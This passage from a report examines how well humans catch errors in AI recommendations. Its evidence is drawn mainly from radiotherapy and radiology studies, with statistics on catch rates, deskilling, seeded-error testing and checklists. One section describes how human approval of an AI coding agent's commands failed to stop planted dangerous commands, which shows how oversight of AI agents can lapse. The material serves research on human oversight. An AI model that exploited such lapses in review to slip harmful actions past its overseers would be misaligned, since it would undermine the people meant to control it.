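| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst in cases of cancer, which mattered most: their share of right decisions fell from 92% to 48% when the AI's estimate was wrong. The advanced residents also recognised bad estimates more readily. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the others.

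Each group had only ten people. Every advanced resident had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of more years on the job. The residents read written descriptions of the findings and did not have to find them on images. A language model wrote the cases, and the correct answers were the agreed opinion of two radiologists. Large errors in short, tidy descriptions are probably easier to spot than errors in a clinic.

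Other studies are less encouraging. The very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues resisted wrong suggestions better than novices but were still misled in more than half of cases. The studies by Schlicker and colleagues and by Court and colleagues included too few experienced reviewers to show whether experience helps. Experience with the exact problem seems to help most, so years of service alone are weak evidence that a reviewer will catch an error.

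### Losing skill through using AI

A reviewer who was competent when the system was introduced may not stay competent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes three ways AI can damage skill. Deskilling is the loss of an ability someone already had. Never-skilling is the failure to develop it, for example if a trainee physicist never has to make a plan. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from the system's errors.

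The best-known evidence of deskilling is a 2025 study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. After the endoscopists' clinics adopted AI, their adenoma detection rate in procedures without it fell by 6 percentage points. Sánchez reports that the study covered 1,443 procedures and that the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

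*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms of the study. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. The study gives good reason to watch for deskilling but does not establish that it happened.

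Laboratory studies are also mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The help did not necessarily cause the difference, because people who ask for help may be weaker to begin with. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on how people use AI and not just on whether they have it.

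These studies agree more clearly that performance with AI is a bad measure of a person's own skill. The puzzle solvers' results with help overstated how well they would do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better at a game with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31, 97 people). A department that wants to know whether its physicists can still recognise a good plan should therefore test them with the system switched off.

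*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As automation improves, people get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in. The paper recommends that reviewers regularly work without AI, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. It also recommends that no one who benefits from an approval should review it.

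One objection is that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an AI agent takes actions that a person must follow as they happen, and that the systems are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. Their paper is a position paper, and they have not tested whether their remedies preserve the ability to catch errors. Regular unaided work still seems worthwhile, since it also gives a department the baseline it needs to judge whether the AI helps.

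### Hazard tests in radiotherapy

The direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, did this with an earlier version of the Radiation Planning Assistant. They chose errors that had happened before and could harm a patient's treatment, and told participants only that they were evaluating how easy the system was to use.

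Four trainee doctors compared prescriptions with the system's request forms. They caught 75% of the errors, and two of the four did not notice that the wrong lymph nodes had been chosen for treatment. The doctors said the form packed too much into a list, so the researchers changed its layout. Five new trainees then caught every error, but with only ten errors in total, the true catch rate could be as low as about 74%. Even so, the first test revealed a fault in the form, and without that test the department might have blamed its staff for the missed errors.

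Four of five radiation therapists who checked CT scans caught all three planted errors. The fifth noticed them too and explained why they were dangerous, but then approved every scan because of distractions in the room. This therapist would have scored perfectly on a test that recorded only what reviewers said.

Medical physicists did worst. They had to approve outlines of the treatment area, which was not normally their job, and the researchers had deleted the outline from ten slices of one scan. After a software fault forced the researchers to restart the test, none of the remaining physicists noticed the gap. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average, so judging by confidence alone would have led to the conclusion that the clinic could rely on their check. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the clinic should not rely on this step to catch bad outlines and that a doctor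 must examine them instead.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Airports use seeded errors during ordinary work. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If the screener passes it, the software records a miss and notifies the screener.

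The method gives screeners practice with threats they may never see in a real bag. It also makes threats less rare, which helps because people are worse at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

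Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect almost disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches even with corrections, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another reason is that someone who expects few errors needs stronger evidence before flagging one. Suppose each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. The scores of correct plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong plans follow the same curve with an average of 2. A plan with a score of *x* is then *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from the wrong group as from the correct group, if the groups are equally common. If a share *p* of plans are wrong, a reviewer who flags any plan that is more likely wrong than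 right should flag those with a score above:

1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

This threshold is 1 when half the plans are wrong and 2.47 when 5% are. The catch rate falls sharply even though the reviewer's eyesight and knowledge have not changed.

| Share of plans that are wrong | Harm of a wrong acceptance compared with a needless delay | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
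| 5% | Equal | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 50 to 1 | 93% | 30% |

The last row shows that a low error rate need not mean a low catch rate. A reviewer who gives a missed error 50 times the weight of a needless delay should flag much more readily, and will raise many more false alarms. A department that punishes every false alarm in effect trains its reviewers to behave as in the middle row.

Tests with many planted errors can therefore overstate how well people will do in ordinary work. A department can get a more realistic figure by mixing a few seeded errors into normal cases:

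1. It chooses errors that the system or its users have really made, and varies them so that reviewers do not simply learn to recognise the fakes.
2. It plants them in copies of real cases, and blocks those copies from ever reaching a patient or a machine.
3. It records the final decision as well as what the reviewer noticed.
4. It tells the reviewer the result straight away, and counts false alarms on the ordinary cases too.

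Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for other purposes. Reviewers who expect punishment have a strong reason to look for the fake cases and neglect the real ones.

### What 24 out of 30 means

If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 80%. The true rate could be quite different, because luck plays a large part in only 30 cases. Let *c* be the true rate. The measured rate usually falls within 1.96 standard errors of it, and the standard error is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/30). The limits of the 95% confidence interval are the values of *c* for which 0.80 is exactly that far away:

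(0.80 − *c*)² = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/30

The two solutions are 0.63 and 0.90, so the true catch rate is probably between about those values. Estimating it to within about 5 percentage points would take around 250 seeded errors. If a department seeds an error in one of every 50 cases, even 30 seeded errors take 1,500 reviews.

Whether 63% would be good enough depends on the system. Suppose 5% of its recommendations are wrong, the reviewer flags 10% of correct ones, and the department accepts at most a 2% chance of error after a pass. The catch rate must then satisfy:

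0.05(1 − *c*) ÷ (0.05(1 − *c*) + 0.95 × 0.90) ≤ 0.02

This gives a minimum catch rate of 65%. A reviewer would need to score at least 25 out of 30 to demonstrate it. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer would need a catch rate of at least 83%. Because a less accurate system needs a better reviewer, a department cannot set one standard of competence for every system it uses.

An overall rate can also conceal that a reviewer misses every error of one type. A reviewer who catches all 24 wrong prescriptions but misses all six wrong outlines still scores 80%. The department should report each type of error separately, although each rate will then be based on even fewer errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 errors of one type, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 94%.

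Few reviewers have to catch enough errors on their own. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which physicists' reviews of radiotherapy plans caught 63% of errors, while those reviews combined with checks by doctors, therapists and measuring equipment caught 97%.

### Why override rates mislead

Seeded errors take effort, so managers may prefer to count how often reviewers reject a recommendation. But the rejection rate mixes three things:

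rejection rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share correct × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Another rejects 30 recommendations at random, of which only one or two are likely to be wrong. Both reject 3% of all recommendations, but the first catches 60% of the wrong ones and the second about 3%. A fall in the rejection rate is also ambiguous, since the system may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

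Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, can ask the user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. The two rates alone cannot show this, since most commands are harmless and people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

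Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked six that the check allowed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

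The result comes from a company that was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The published account doesn't give false alarm rates in the trial for either the people or the software. People who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw the command early. A physicist who reviews six plans a day is in a very different position from someone approving dozens of commands an hour. But the trial shows how badly approval can work when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, even if the danger is visible on the screen. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

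### What checklists and training add

A checklist can help a reviewer who knows enough to find an error but might forget to look for it. In a 2022 study, Nealon and colleagues gave eight physicists ten automatically generated radiotherapy plans, five of which contained an error. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more with a checklist.

| Reviewers | Errors caught without the checklist | Errors caught with it |
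|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Trainee physicists | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant, but they all used the checklist in the second round, after practising on ten plans. The researchers avoided this problem with the trainees by randomly assigning them to work with or without the checklist. The difference between the two groups of trainees was not significant. The paper also gives an average of 2.9 errors out of five for trainees without the checklist, which is 58%, not 53%, so the true gap may be smaller.

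The checklist helped most with things the physicists could judge but often did not check. With it, they caught 75% of plans with a wrongly scaled dose, up from 25%. The checklist helped much less when trainees lacked the underlying knowledge. When the treatment area did not match the prescription, the checklist raised the share of trainees who noticed from 0% to 17%, and the share of physicists from 50% to 100%.

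The physicists' version of the list had 90 items, and most of the physicists found it too long. For the trainees, the researchers cut it to 18, keeping the items about known failures of automated planning. Reviewers reported that neither version made the review longer. A short list of a system's usual failures therefore looks like a way to improve reviews without lengthening them, provided that someone updates it when the system changes.

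The evidence on training is weaker, partly because only 60% of the physicists and 29% of the trainees said they had gone through all the videos and documents. Nealon and colleagues expect that participants would have found more errors if they had all done so, but their study did not test this.

They plan to make new users review test plans with seeded errors, and to give more training to anyone who misses one. Passing such a test is better evidence of competence than attending a course, but a short test can easily misjudge people. With five seeded errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors on average has a 59% chance of finding all five. A reviewer who catches 60% has an 8% chance, or a higher one if the department allows several attempts. A longer test with a pass mark below 100% would fail fewer good reviewers, but it should still fail anyone who misses an error that could kill a patient.
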